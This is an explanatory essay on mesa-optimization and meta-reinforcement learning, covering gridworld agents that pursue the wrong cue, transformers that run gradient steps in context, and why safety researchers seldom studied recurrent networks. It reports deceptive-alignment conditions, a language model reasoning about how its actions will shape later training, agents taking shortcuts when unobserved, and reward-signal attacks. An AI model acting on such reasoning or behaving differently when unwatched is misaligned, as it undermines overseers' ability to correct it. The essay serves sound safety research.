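A group at DeepMind did use networks of this kind for safety research. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper, led the study that compared trained networks with Bayesian agents. He and his six co-authors on that study all contributed to *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya et al., 2021), which lists the group's affiliation as "AGI Safety Analysis".

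Mikulik and colleagues justified their work partly on safety grounds. They hoped eventually to sort agents into classes that compute the same thing, so that a finding about one agent would hold for its whole class. Their comparison method doesn't require either agent to be optimal, so it can be used beyond bandits. They expected the main difficulty to be generating test histories that cover enough of what a more complex agent might experience. The study produced a well-supported account of what the networks compute, but it did not test what happens when two objectives diverge.

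Déletang and colleagues ran safety experiments on agents that had a single layer of 128 LSTM units and moved around small gridworlds. In one experiment, a reward pill lay at the left or right end of a T-shaped maze whose floor was either grass or sand. They trained agent A in mazes where the type of floor always corresponded to the pill's side, and agent B in mazes where the two varied independently.

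In the mazes A had trained on, both agents went left in 99.6% of runs when the pill was on the left. The researchers then moved the pill without regard to the floor. B still went left for a left-hand pill 99.6% of the time, and A only 53.6%. A's figure is close to what an agent that ignored the pill would score. If $F$ is the floor and each type is equally common,

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{pill placed left}) = \sum_{F} P(\text{left} \mid F, \text{pill left})\,P(F),$$

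and for an agent that only follows the floor this is $1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. When the researchers changed the floor instead, A followed it about 99% of the time.

This is essentially the experiment on two correlated goals, with a recurrent agent. It shows that an agent with a nearly perfect record can be following the wrong cue, and that a simple intervention can expose this. However, the agent did not have to discover the pill's location from rewards, so the result concerns a goal stored in the weights rather than one acquired during a trial.

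Two other tests compared agents trained on narrow and varied tasks. An agent trained with the reward only in the southern part of a room collected it 98.6% of the time there, but 71% of the time in the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An agent trained with rewards everywhere succeeded at least 98% of the time in each part. In another gridworld, the reward was behind a door that was sometimes locked. When the door was open, an agent trained only with locked doors still picked up the key 99.6% of the time, compared with 51% for an agent trained with both locked and open doors. This resembles Barnett's concern about keys, but the habit did little harm here because the agent still went on to the reward.

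In one memory test, the agent saw a cue at the start of a corridor and had to turn left or right at the end. An agent without any recurrent units almost always turned the correct way. It stored the cue in its position by walking along one wall. When the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall halfway along, it reached the correct end in 11% of runs for one cue and under 1% for the other. The LSTM agent recovered from the push 99.6% of the time. Researchers who look for an inner algorithm only in the hidden state could therefore miss part of it.

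*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* acknowledges that its method is laborious and depends on someone thinking of the right hypothesis, which was easy with a floor in plain view but may be very hard in a complex environment. The researchers gave no confidence intervals. They also compared individual agents, with 1,000 test runs for each set of probabilities, rather than many agents trained in the same way. So they established that agent A followed the floor, but not how often training in such mazes produces an agent that does. Finding out would require training agents by the hundred, which was feasible because networks this small needed little compute.

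## Whether findings on small networks hold for later models

Experiments on small recurrent agents matter to safety research only if the results also hold for the systems people worry about. Most of those are now language models, which use transformers rather than recurrent networks and learn mainly by predicting text. The comparison is still worth attempting because language models, like the networks of 2016, adapt to new tasks while their weights stay fixed.

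### Learning from a prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3 made the effect famous in 2020 under the name in-context learning, which *Context Collapse* (2026) defines as learning from examples in the model's input without any change to its weights. For example, a prompt might contain six restaurant reviews, with favourable ones labelled K and unfavourable ones labelled M, followed by a seventh with no label. A good model labels the seventh by the same rule. Another prompt can swap the letters, so the weights can't hold the answer, just as they couldn't hold the winning picture in DeepMind's version of Harlow's task.

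The memory works differently, though. A recurrent network has to fit everything it learns about a task into its hidden state. A transformer's attention layers compare the current position with every earlier one and fetch information from those that match. If $x_t$ is everything the network receives at step $t$, the two designs compute

$$h_t = f_\theta(x_t, h_{t-1}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad y_t = g_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

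The recurrent network on the left updates a summary, while the transformer on the right works from the full history each time.

The training signal differs too. Pretraining, the long first stage of a language model's training, scores the model on how well it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its predictions don't change the text. An RL² network has to pull an arm to learn about it, so its training rewards exploration in a way that pretraining doesn't.

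Nobody designs the family of tasks that a language model learns from. A document is a bit like a trial, because its early parts help to predict its later ones, and Hubinger argued in 2020 that predicting what a person will write next requires working out from the prompt what that person is trying to do. But nobody can write down the distribution of such tasks, so researchers have no equivalent of the Bayes-optimal choices they compared the bandit networks with.

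### Whether recurrence matters

Abram Demski asked in 2020 why people treated improvement with frozen weights as a sign of inner optimization in a reinforcement learning agent but not in GPT-3. One possible reason was that GPT-3 has no recurrence, and the DeepMind group had named lasting network activity as a condition for the effect.

A commenter replied that a history and a recurrence are not really different. A hidden state is a function of the history that usually loses information, so a large enough network with access to the whole history can recompute anything the hidden state would have held.

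Another commenter objected that this holds only for agents with unlimited computing power, and gave a counterexample. Suppose a function $f$ is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. An agent must first announce some $y$ and later produce a $z$ with $f(z) = y$, while an opponent tries to guess $z$ in advance. The agent should pick $z$ at random, announce $f(z)$ and keep $z$ in memory. A recurrent network can do that. A transformer's history contains only the announced $y$, so it would have to reverse $f$ to recover $z$. The commenter then withdrew most of the objection, because if the random bits are part of the input, they are also in the history, and the transformer can recompute $z$ from them.

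Another comment was that GPT-3 does not control its history, whereas a recurrent network would control its memory. That gap has narrowed because current language models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input for their next step.

The remaining difference is in how many steps can build on one another. After 100 pulls, a recurrent network has updated its state 100 times in sequence, whereas a transformer with seven layers has seven stages of computation per token, however long the prompt. This doesn't matter for tallying wins and losses, since a single layer can add up a hundred results at once. It might matter a great deal for learning in which each idea depends on the one before, and Steven Byrnes later based an objection on it.

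### Gradient steps inside a transformer

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) most directly follows up on the question of what inner algorithm training produces. It takes the term "mesa-optimization" from the 2019 paper and applies it to a learning process that runs inside a single pass through the network.

The basic idea fits in one line of algebra. Suppose each number in a sequence is a fixed multiple of the one before, $s_{t+1} = \phi\, s_t$, and the multiple $\phi$ varies from sequence to sequence. A learner starts with the guess $\phi = 0$ and takes one gradient step, of size $\eta$, to reduce its squared errors on the sequence so far. Its next prediction is then

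$$\hat s_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} (s_{t'}\, s_t)\; s_{t'+1}.$$

A simplified attention layer computes exactly this. It compares the current number with each earlier one by multiplying them, multiplies the result by the number that followed the earlier one, and adds up the products. After 4, 2, 1 the sum is $4 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 10$, and with $\eta = 0.05$ the prediction is 0.5, which is correct. But after 8, 4, 2 the same $\eta$ gives 4 instead of 1. One step of fixed size can't suit every sequence, so further layers can improve the prediction.

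Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences of states from simulated systems. Each sequence had its own hidden rule, a matrix or in some tasks a small neural network, that determined how each state led to the next. Their evidence is strongest for the simplest network, which had a single layer of simplified attention. Its trained weights had almost exactly the pattern required for a step of gradient descent, and its outputs matched one such step perfectly once the researchers also fitted the starting guess. Ordinary training had produced the inner algorithm that MAML's designers wrote by hand.

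For deeper networks the evidence is less direct:

- In a six-layer version, an expression with 16 numbers per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers found this expression hard to interpret, though.
- In full transformers with three or seven attention layers, the error fell with sequence length almost exactly as it does for three or seven steps of an algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues derived. They had tuned that algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the network.
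- Simple read-outs could predict the next item better from later layers than from earlier ones, as one would expect if each layer improves the answer.

Matching error curves and read-outs are the same kinds of evidence that left room for doubt about the recurrent networks. The single-layer result is stronger evidence than any available for the LSTMs of 2016, because the researchers could check the single-layer model's weights directly.

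The finding conflicts less than it seems to with that of Rabinowitz, whose trained LSTMs learned every part of a regression task at once, unlike gradient descent. The deeper transformers also transform the data as they run gradient descent, so that later steps make progress in all directions at a similar rate. With enough layers, the procedure reaches the regularized least-squares solution, which is also the Bayesian answer for a suitable prior. The LSTMs and the transformers therefore end up near the same predictions, though they may compute them differently.

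One result closely matches a finding from the bandit experiments. The researchers tested their trained transformers on a new task, regression from examples, with inputs and labels alternating in the sequence. The networks improved as they saw more examples, although nobody had trained them to do this. But they had learned in training to pair every item with the next, so they also paired each label with the following, unrelated input. With $n$ examples this creates $n-1$ false pairs, and the error rises briefly before it falls. The inner algorithm applied an assumption from its training tasks to a task where that assumption was false, much as a network trained on linked arms would misjudge independent ones.

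Hubinger and colleagues counted gradient descent as an optimizer, so the term "mesa-optimizer" fits a network that takes gradient steps better than one that converts tallies into choices. The objective is squared prediction error on the sequence so far, which is nearly the same as the objective used in outer training. No part of the network needs to compute that error, because the step follows directly from the data, and it is unclear whether an objective that appears only in its gradient counts as "explicitly represented". The process adjusts a temporary model of a sequence and has no plans or preferences about anything outside that sequence. These transformers are good evidence that training can install an optimization procedure, but they provide hardly any evidence about misaligned goals.

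### Do real language models do this?

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) distinguish the claim that some set of transformer weights makes in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent on a given task from the claim that the weights of real pretrained models do so on any task. They accept that there is support for the first claim but argue that this support is little evidence for the second.

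Their main complaint is that earlier studies, including one by von Oswald's group, trained transformers only on regression examples and then tested them on regression, whereas real language models learn from text that nobody arranged in that way. The 2023 sequence study partly answers this complaint, because its networks trained on ordinary next-item prediction, but each network still saw sequences from only one synthetic family.

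Another dispute is whether the weights of real models match the theory. For a model the size of LLaMa-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, the construction that Shen and colleagues examined requires more than 99.99% of the entries in two matrices to be zero. The real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This difference may matter less than it seems, since a network can carry out the same computation in rotated coordinates, where those entries are no longer zero.

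The order of the examples gives a stronger argument against equivalence with gradient descent. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order doesn't affect the result. Shen and colleagues showed LLaMa-7B eight examples in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The variation didn't match that of gradient descent or of two common variants that process examples in turn. This rules out a strict equivalence, but gradient-like steps could still be part of what a large model does.

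They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. *From Words to Numbers* (2024), which tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 3 could do regression from examples in a prompt, also describes it as under debate.

### Larger agents trained on reward

DeepMind's AdA, presented in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), is the clearest test of whether meta-RL itself scales. It broadly follows the 2016 method, but a transformer with hundreds of millions of parameters replaced a 48-unit LSTM, and the tasks came from an enormous, automatically generated range of three-dimensional worlds whose rules the agent had to discover by experiment. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability.

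AdA adapted to unfamiliar tasks in this range about as quickly as people did. It adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. These results support the behavioural claims of Duan and Wang's groups well beyond bandits, and fit their finding that the training distribution determines what the agent can learn. However, the new worlds came from the same generator as the training worlds. The results also don't show whether AdA's inner algorithm plans, keeps statistics or does something else.

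Another line of work does the outer training without reward. In 2022 Laskin and colleagues recorded reinforcement learning algorithms as they improved at many tasks, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in those records. They called this algorithm distillation, and reported that the transformer improved at new tasks without weight changes. The bandit transformer that Sasnauskas and colleagues attacked with false rewards in 2025 belongs to the same broad field, in-context reinforcement learning. It failed under attack, and this small-scale result ought to carry over to any agent whose only evidence about its task is a reward signal that someone else can alter.

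Researchers have since applied the two-loop method to language agents. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains a language model on its total reward across several attempts at the same task, as RL² did with two episodes per maze. Between attempts, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which goes into its next prompt. On Sokoban, Minesweeper and a simulated shopping site, it did better than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

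Part of this agent's memory is therefore in readable English, unlike an LSTM's hidden state. This should be useful to safety researchers, though the reflection may not contain everything that influences the next attempt. Language agents that train over many steps also easily meet the conditions under which Sharkey expected learned optimization by default.

### A model of the training process

Some of the worries of 2019 were out of reach for small networks whatever the experimenters did. The main one is deceptive alignment, or behaving well in training only to avoid modification. Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for it:

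1. The model's objective extends across weight updates, so that it has a reason to care what training will do to it.
2. The model understands that a training process is selecting it for some base objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to end eventually, for instance because training stops.

Nothing in a bandit network's inputs describes outer training, and knowing about it wouldn't help the network earn more reward. An experimenter could add an input that signals "training" or "test" and reward different behaviour in each, but the experimenter would then have supplied the understanding that the second condition is about. Testing whether a model works this out for itself requires a model that knows what training is, and language models are trained on text that describes it.

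There is now some evidence that language models use what they know about training. Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed transcripts of standard evaluations of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, for the safety organization Apollo Research and reported their findings in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Occasionally the model reasoned that its outputs might become training data and that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account in deciding how to act. The evaluators had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the environments did not mention training or future models.

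This bears most directly on the second condition, but also on the first, since a model that considers what kind of agent it wants to be in future situations is thinking beyond the current episode. The examples don't amount to deceptive alignment. GLM-5.3 appeared to think its developers intended the goals it was protecting, and such reasoning doesn't by itself show that a model expects training to end. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could protect bad goals just as well.

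A model can also be wrong about its training. OpenAI describes cases in which a model correctly recognizes an alignment test, where it ought to refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. Towards the end of reinforcement learning for capabilities, some of its models reasoned so elaborately about such matters that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training. No bandit experiment would have suggested this problem, because the experimenters always knew what information the network had.

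Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. They want researchers to study it throughout training, not just in the finished model. Mikulik and colleagues set a precedent with small networks by comparing their runs at successive stages of training.

### Will people write the learning algorithm?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, has a more basic objection to treating any of this research as a preview of powerful AI. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he describes a path to AGI with three features. People write an outer algorithm that searches for an inner one. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so its programmers can't say how the inner algorithm learns. The inner algorithm, running on its own, is the generally intelligent system. Byrnes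 thinks AGI will not be developed by a path with all three features.

He pointed out that people invented and programmed every learning algorithm in common use. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on a few simple principles, whereas automated search is good at finding things that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated, such as image classifiers. He thought meta-learning research mostly adjusted a few settings in algorithms that people had designed, though he allowed for exceptions.

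RL² is such an exception, because no one wrote the rule by which the network learns about the bandit's arms, and researchers needed years of analysis to describe such rules even approximately. The one-layer transformer is another. In both cases, though, researchers found something familiar inside the network, either the statistics a Bayesian would keep or a gradient step. Training rediscovered simple algorithms that people already had. Byrnes would roughly predict that the algorithms are simple, but not that training would find them.

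His argument about time is stronger. If it took a month to tell whether an inner algorithm could build up real understanding of a subject, ten years of outer training would fit only 120 trials in sequence. Running many copies in parallel would give more data per update but no more sequential updates. The bandit networks could train on thousands of trials because each one was so short, and all of meta-RL's successes, including AdA's, come from tasks with short trials.

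Byrnes also argued that a learned algorithm would run far less efficiently than a written one, since training has to assemble it from whatever operations the architecture provides. In the discussion that followed, he doubted that a plain LSTM could do anything like tree search except through a hugely wasteful emulation. The Sokoban agents are some evidence against this, since a convolutional LSTM learned to search and did better than networks with planning built in. However, its memory already matched the layout of the board, and outperforming other neural networks doesn't show that it is efficient compared with a hand-written solver.

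In March 2026, Byrnes restated the argument as it applies to language models in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. He imagines a transformer trained to imitate another network as that network learns an Atari game over a million weight updates. Once its own weights are frozen, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of those updates in its activations, which he considers impossible in practice. He accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few weight updates, citing von Oswald's earlier work, but is reluctant to take the algorithm distillation results at face value.

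Byrnes's test case is a language model trained on text with all traces of linear algebra removed. He predicts that, even with textbooks on the subject in its prompt, the model could not solve problems that go beyond them. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrices, and each pass through the model has a limited number of layers in which to build one idea on another. He argues that notes the model writes for itself don't help, because the next pass has to interpret them from scratch.

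One commenter replied that a model could learn to write explanations that its own early layers can absorb quickly, and that reinforcement learning could select for this skill, though inefficiently. Another thought that longer reinforcement learning runs would put increasing pressure on models to learn within a single attempt. The experiment with linear algebra removed would be a good way to test whether Byrnes or the commenters are right. Byrnes knew of nobody who had run it when he wrote.

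The results on small networks support Byrnes on one point, since none of the networks learned a kind of task outside its training family. But AdA shows that researchers can make the family far wider, and the disagreement is about whether any family they could train on would be wide enough to teach a network to master a new field. Bandit experiments can't settle that, though the experiment on how many tasks a network needs before it learns to learn would address a smaller version of the question.

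### Which lessons transferred

The behavioural finding from the 2016 papers held up best in later models, including GPT-3. Networks of very different designs, trained on reward or on prediction, adapt without any change to their weights when their training makes adaptation useful, and what they learn well depends on what they were trained on.

The methodological lesson has also held. Performance doesn't identify the algorithm inside an LSTM or a language model, and for both, the better evidence came from weights, activations and carefully chosen departures from the training tasks. The specific mechanisms found in small networks are a poorer guide to later models. Tallies of wins and losses explain a bandit network because the task requires nothing more, and there is no reason to expect a language model's method to be as simple.

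Results about objectives transfer least directly to later models. Unlike a bandit network, a language model usually gets no reward as an input while it works, so it must infer from its instructions and surroundings what its graders want. That is why Højmark and colleagues had to change what their models believed about the grader. The logic of the older experiments still applies, but researchers must also ask whether a model that can recognize a test would act the same way if it thought nobody was testing it.

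## Why safety researchers seldom worked with them

*Risks from Learned Optimization* appeared thirty-one months after the two meta-RL papers of November 2016. In that time, safety researchers published research agendas, a set of test environments and a good deal of theory, but very little of this work involved recurrent networks trained on families of tasks. Participants have given some of the reasons. Other explanations are guesses that are consistent with the dates, and the researchers may also have been right to work on something else.

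### The agendas of 2016

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out five problems that they thought were ready for experiments, using an office-cleaning robot as the example:

- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: its owners can't check its work often enough.
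- Safe exploration: it tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it uses strategies it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, before the meta-RL papers, so it could not have cited them. It doesn't discuss optimizers arising inside trained systems, and its classification has no obvious place for them. Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by what went wrong in the design. In the first case, the designer wrote the wrong objective. In the second, the designer has a good objective that is impractical to evaluate often. In the third, the objective is right and the system would behave correctly with perfect beliefs, but it has too little data or too limited a model. An agent that knows where the doors are but walks to a red object instead doesn't fit any of these descriptions well.

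"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes closest to discussing mesa-optimization in a footnote about hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which a top-level agent delegates work to sub-agents and rewards them for completing it. The footnote says that the sub-agents might act against the top-level agent's real goals, much as people worry that the top-level agent will act against theirs. But designers build these sub-agents deliberately, whereas a mesa-optimizer arises during training without anyone designing it.

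Two suggestions in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" look odd in hindsight. The paper proposed training a model on many different distributions as a possible protection against distributional shift, in the hope that it would cope with a new one. It also proposed testing for side effects by keeping the goal the same and using a new random obstacle course in every episode. Training a recurrent network in such varied environments, with its own rewards as input, is most of the recipe for meta-RL. Three years later, Hubinger and colleagues argued that varied tasks make mesa-optimizers more likely, and suggested restricting the range of tasks.

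The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the safety of very advanced AI, announced its own machine learning agenda in July 2016 (*New paper*, 2016). *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight research topics, including getting a system to detect when its training data leaves a question open and limiting the system's impact on the world. The eight did not include the emergence of optimizers inside trained systems, and this agenda also predates the meta-RL papers.

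The agenda by Taylor and colleagues did contain some of the relevant ideas, though. It retold a well-known parable about an army neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had actually learned to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs of each side's tanks were taken in different weather. This is the same ambiguity as in the red doors example, and the agenda's remedy was a system that recognizes the ambiguity and asks its user. The agenda also said that a system has an incentive to conceal defects in its objective if it knows its programmers would repair them. This resembles the later argument about deceptive alignment, except that here the programmers specified the faulty objective themselves.

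### An idea without an experiment

The missing idea did exist under another name. The LessWrong Wiki traces something similar to a December 2003 message by Wei Dai to the SL4 mailing list. It also lists two posts about "daemons" that Jessica Taylor, the first author of MIRI's agenda, wrote in February 2017, three months after the meta-RL papers. In one, she asked whether daemons are a problem for ideal agents, and in the other she argued that maximally efficient agents would probably have an immune system against them. Both titles are about idealized agents, not networks that someone could train.

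Arbital's article on daemons comes closer to ordinary machine learning. It lists several conditions, at least one of which should hold wherever a powerful AI applies optimization pressure. One is that the pressure is reliably known to be too weak to create a daemon. The article says the pressure seems too weak in all current systems, but questions whether this is reliably known. Another condition is that the thing being optimized is too restricted to contain a daemon. The article's example is a three-layer non-recurrent network with fewer than a trillion neurons, which would "probably not erupt daemons" however hard anyone optimized it.

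The article uses the word "non-recurrent" but doesn't discuss whether recurrent networks deserved a look, and it doesn't mention meta-RL. If it dates from 2016, as the wiki supposes, it may predate the first meta-RL papers.

*Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*, one of the later posts that the wiki lists, is more suggestive. Its author feared that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible if the difficulty of preventing rare failures coincided with "an unlucky empirical situation", a phrase that links to Arbital's article on daemons. So at least one person who took daemons seriously thought that whether they would appear was an empirical question, but this didn't lead to experiments on the recurrent networks.

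### The experiments people did run

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) provided the kind of test suite that Amodei and colleagues had called for. All eight authors worked at DeepMind, where Wang's group had published its meta-RL paper a year earlier. It cites neither that paper nor RL², and doesn't raise the problem of learned optimizers.

Each of their environments is a grid of at most ten by ten squares. It has a reward function $R$, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function $R^*$, which measures what the designers actually want. They divided safety problems in two:

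$$R \neq R^* \;\;\text{(specification)}, \qquad R = R^* \;\;\text{(robustness)}.$$

Safety researchers thought specification problems should probably have priority. An agent has a reason to overcome a robustness problem because doing so earns it more reward, but a faulty reward function gives it no reason to correct the fault.

Suppose the trained agent has its own objective, $O$, that agreed with $R$ during training. Because the reward function was correct, this is a robustness problem under Leike and colleagues' scheme. But the argument that such problems correct themselves fails once the agent leaves training, because what it then has reason to do depends on $O$. The scheme has no symbol for $O$, and a researcher who used it to choose what to study would have classed this problem among the less urgent ones.

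One of Leike and colleagues' environments comes close to meta-RL. The agent enters one of three rooms and picks one of two boxes. In the green room, a friend guesses which box the agent will pick and puts the reward there. In the red room, an enemy puts the reward where the agent is least likely to look. In the white room, the reward is placed at random, and the researchers say that "a simple two-armed bandit strategy suffices". The friend and the enemy both base their guesses on the agent's past choices, so memory would help. But the networks tested were feedforward, with two layers of 100 units, and had no memory. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured the networks' scores against those of the best policy that never changes. A recurrent agent that kept its memory from one choice to the next and trained across varied rooms would have been close to an RL² agent.

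Leike and colleagues also deliberately avoided training on a family of tasks in their test of distributional shift. Agents learned to cross a bridge over lava and were then tested with the bridge moved by one square. Both types of agent did badly, sometimes running straight at the lava. The researchers explained that the test would no longer have required much generalization if the agents had trained on many versions. This choice was sensible for their purposes, but it excluded the training condition under which an inner algorithm tends to appear.

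In another environment, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing if the supervisor is absent. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both types of agent learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. Although the environment resembles a test for deception, this behavior was not deceptive alignment, because it was exactly what training had rewarded.

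Work on human feedback was the other main experimental effort. In 2017, Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, and five others, including Leike, published a method for training agents from human preferences instead of a hand-written reward. Leike and colleagues reasoned that if a learned reward function matched the performance function, the specification problem would disappear. In November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* turned this into a research programme for getting agents to do what their users intend.

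This work is about what outer training should reward, a problem Hubinger later called outer alignment. Solving it doesn't ensure that the trained model adopts the rewarded objective, which is the problem he called inner alignment. But in 2017 nobody knew how to specify a good reward for most tasks people care about, so it was reasonable to start with outer alignment. Training from human feedback later became a standard way of making language models useful, so it is hard to argue that these researchers chose badly.

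MIRI's theorists were meanwhile studying agents that are part of the world they act in, and published this work as *Embedded Agency* (2019). Scott Garrabrant, one of these theorists, also co-wrote the learned optimization paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Embedded Agency* cites. So the people closest to the idea of learned optimizers were working mainly on theory.

### No settled name or definition

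The simplest explanation for the lack of experiments is that researchers didn't yet have a clear concept to test. The post *Open question* asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a daemon. It named "understanding what we are talking about" as the most serious difficulty and said that people needed a better understanding of words such as "daemon" and "optimization". The meta-RL papers used different words, so someone looking for "daemons" in the machine learning literature would not have found a paper about "fast" reinforcement learning algorithms.

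In the AXRP interview, Hubinger said that the 2019 paper had a glossary because one of its aims was to define things and create terminology. So participants thought the vocabulary was inadequate, but any claim that this stopped someone from running an experiment is conjecture.

The lack of an agreed definition of a learned goal needn't have stopped safety researchers, who had no agreed definition of a side effect in 2017 either. Leike and colleagues described several proposed measures of side effects and a weakness of each, then wrote a rule that they knew would apply only to their one environment. The agent loses 5 points for leaving a box against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner, because it can't move the box back. Someone could have studied learned goals in the same way, with a test for one particular pair of cues.

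The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer may even have made these networks less attractive to study, because it depends on a model's internals rather than its behaviour. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Hubinger how often existing networks were mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea. He guessed that most were not, and said researchers couldn't look inside a network well enough to know whether it was searching.

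Someone who holds this view would see little point in training another RL² agent and measuring its score. This is a documented reason for not running the most obvious experiment, but a weaker reason for not examining the networks, because by the time of the interview his co-author Vladimir Mikulik had already examined small ones and found states that resembled a Bayesian agent's.

### Who had the idea and who had the networks

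Another explanation is a division of labour. The people who discussed daemons did theory, while the people who trained the recurrent networks wanted faster learners or a model of the prefrontal cortex, so nobody interested in daemons was training the networks that could have been used to study them.

Hubinger's recollections support the first half. In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, he said he first encountered the idea of optimization daemons as an undergraduate at a MIRI summer programme. He and others he met there began work on what became the 2019 paper. The paper led to an internship at OpenAI, where he did what he described as theoretical research with Christiano. He drafted his proposals for experiments there in 2019. RL² had come partly from OpenAI, so he was working at one of the institutions that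 had produced the networks his paper called the closest existing case.

The division was far from complete, though. John Schulman was an author of both *Concrete Problems* and RL², published five months apart. Ilya Sutskever, also an author of RL², gave detailed comments on a draft of *Concrete Problems*. Pedro Ortega was an author of *AI Safety Gridworlds* and later first author of the 2019 paper that explained why meta-trained networks approximate Bayesian agents. MIRI also worked on more than theory. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) presents a project on systems that resemble present-day machine learning, and Max Harms and others at MIRI helped Leike and colleagues design the absent supervisor environment.

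So the relevant people often worked in the same building, and sometimes on the same paper. This weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, since Schulman could have known both subjects well without connecting them. When he worked on *Concrete Problems*, no one had published an account of learned optimizers that he could have connected to his recurrent networks, except perhaps in an article on Arbital.

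### What readers of the forum knew

The reception of Adam Scholl's 2020 post is good evidence of what one part of the community knew about this work. Scholl reported the DeepMind results on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, nearly four years after the first papers. Before Rohin Shah objected to the post, it had 58 points, which he said was the highest score in the forum's history.

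Shah called the result "extremely basic RL theory". He apologized for sounding confrontational and said he blamed the community as a whole, not Scholl, who had explained that he worked in neither machine learning nor safety research. The moderator who had selected the post for wider attention said they had relied mostly on the judgment of two others. After reading Shah's comment, the moderator withdrew the endorsement, but admitted to not having properly checked Shah's argument either.

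Some replies defended the readers. One commenter pointed out that many machine learning experts have never worked on reinforcement learning, so it would be strange to expect forum readers to know its theory. Shah answered that he didn't mind people needing explanations but objected to what they had concluded. Another commenter worried that such criticism would discourage people from posting when researchers at DeepMind or OpenAI describe something that sounds like mesa-optimization. That concern is fair, since a community that relies on volunteers to read the literature needs them to keep reporting what they find, even if they sometimes misjudge it.

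The score is also a poor measure of what readers believed. Hubinger upvoted the post despite his doubts about the evidence. One commenter had reproduced the two-step and picture-task experiments from the 2018 paper and written a blog post about them, which suggests that cost and difficulty were not the main obstacles to working with the networks.

Shah's charge therefore explains the post's reception better than the lack of experiments. The people who published safety experiments in 2016 and 2017 knew reinforcement learning very well. Amodei and colleagues even mentioned that treating an agent's beliefs as its state can turn a partially observable problem into an ordinary one. This is part of the theory that Shah later said made the meta-RL results predictable. But they mentioned it in a discussion of reward hacking and had no reason to apply it to learned optimizers.

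### Too obvious to study

If specialists found the adaptation predictable, they may have thought it wasn't worth an experiment. Shah's and Hubinger's reactions fit this. Before Shah commented, Hubinger had discussed his doubts about the post with another researcher, Adam Shimi, but had not posted them. Shah said he had limited time and didn't think repeating himself in comments was a good use of it. Specialists' reservations could easily have stayed private in this way while everyone else learned about the results from the more exciting accounts.

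But neither of them said that he had considered studying these networks and decided they were too obvious, so the explanation is conjecture, and there is fairly strong evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues understood the theory better than almost anyone, and they used it to make a precise prediction about what the hidden state should contain. Mikulik and colleagues then tested that prediction. Of these researchers, those who found adaptation least mysterious looked most closely at how it worked.

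Shah was also open to experiments on small agents. In 2019 he proposed his own way to show that a network's abilities can generalize when its goal doesn't. He objected to the 2020 argument because he thought it drew the wrong conclusion from one result.

### Waiting for more advanced systems

The best-documented explanation covers only one paper. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) says that it concentrates on theory partly because mesa-optimization was expected mainly in more advanced systems. This opinion was older than the paper, as Arbital had already remarked that the systems of the time seemed too weak to produce daemons.

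Hubinger still held a version of this view in 2021, when he told the AXRP podcast that the agents of OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, probably had "a lot of heuristics" and no very coherent internal objective. A researcher who doubts that such a capable system contains a real mesa-objective is unlikely to look for one in a 48-unit network trained on bandit problems.

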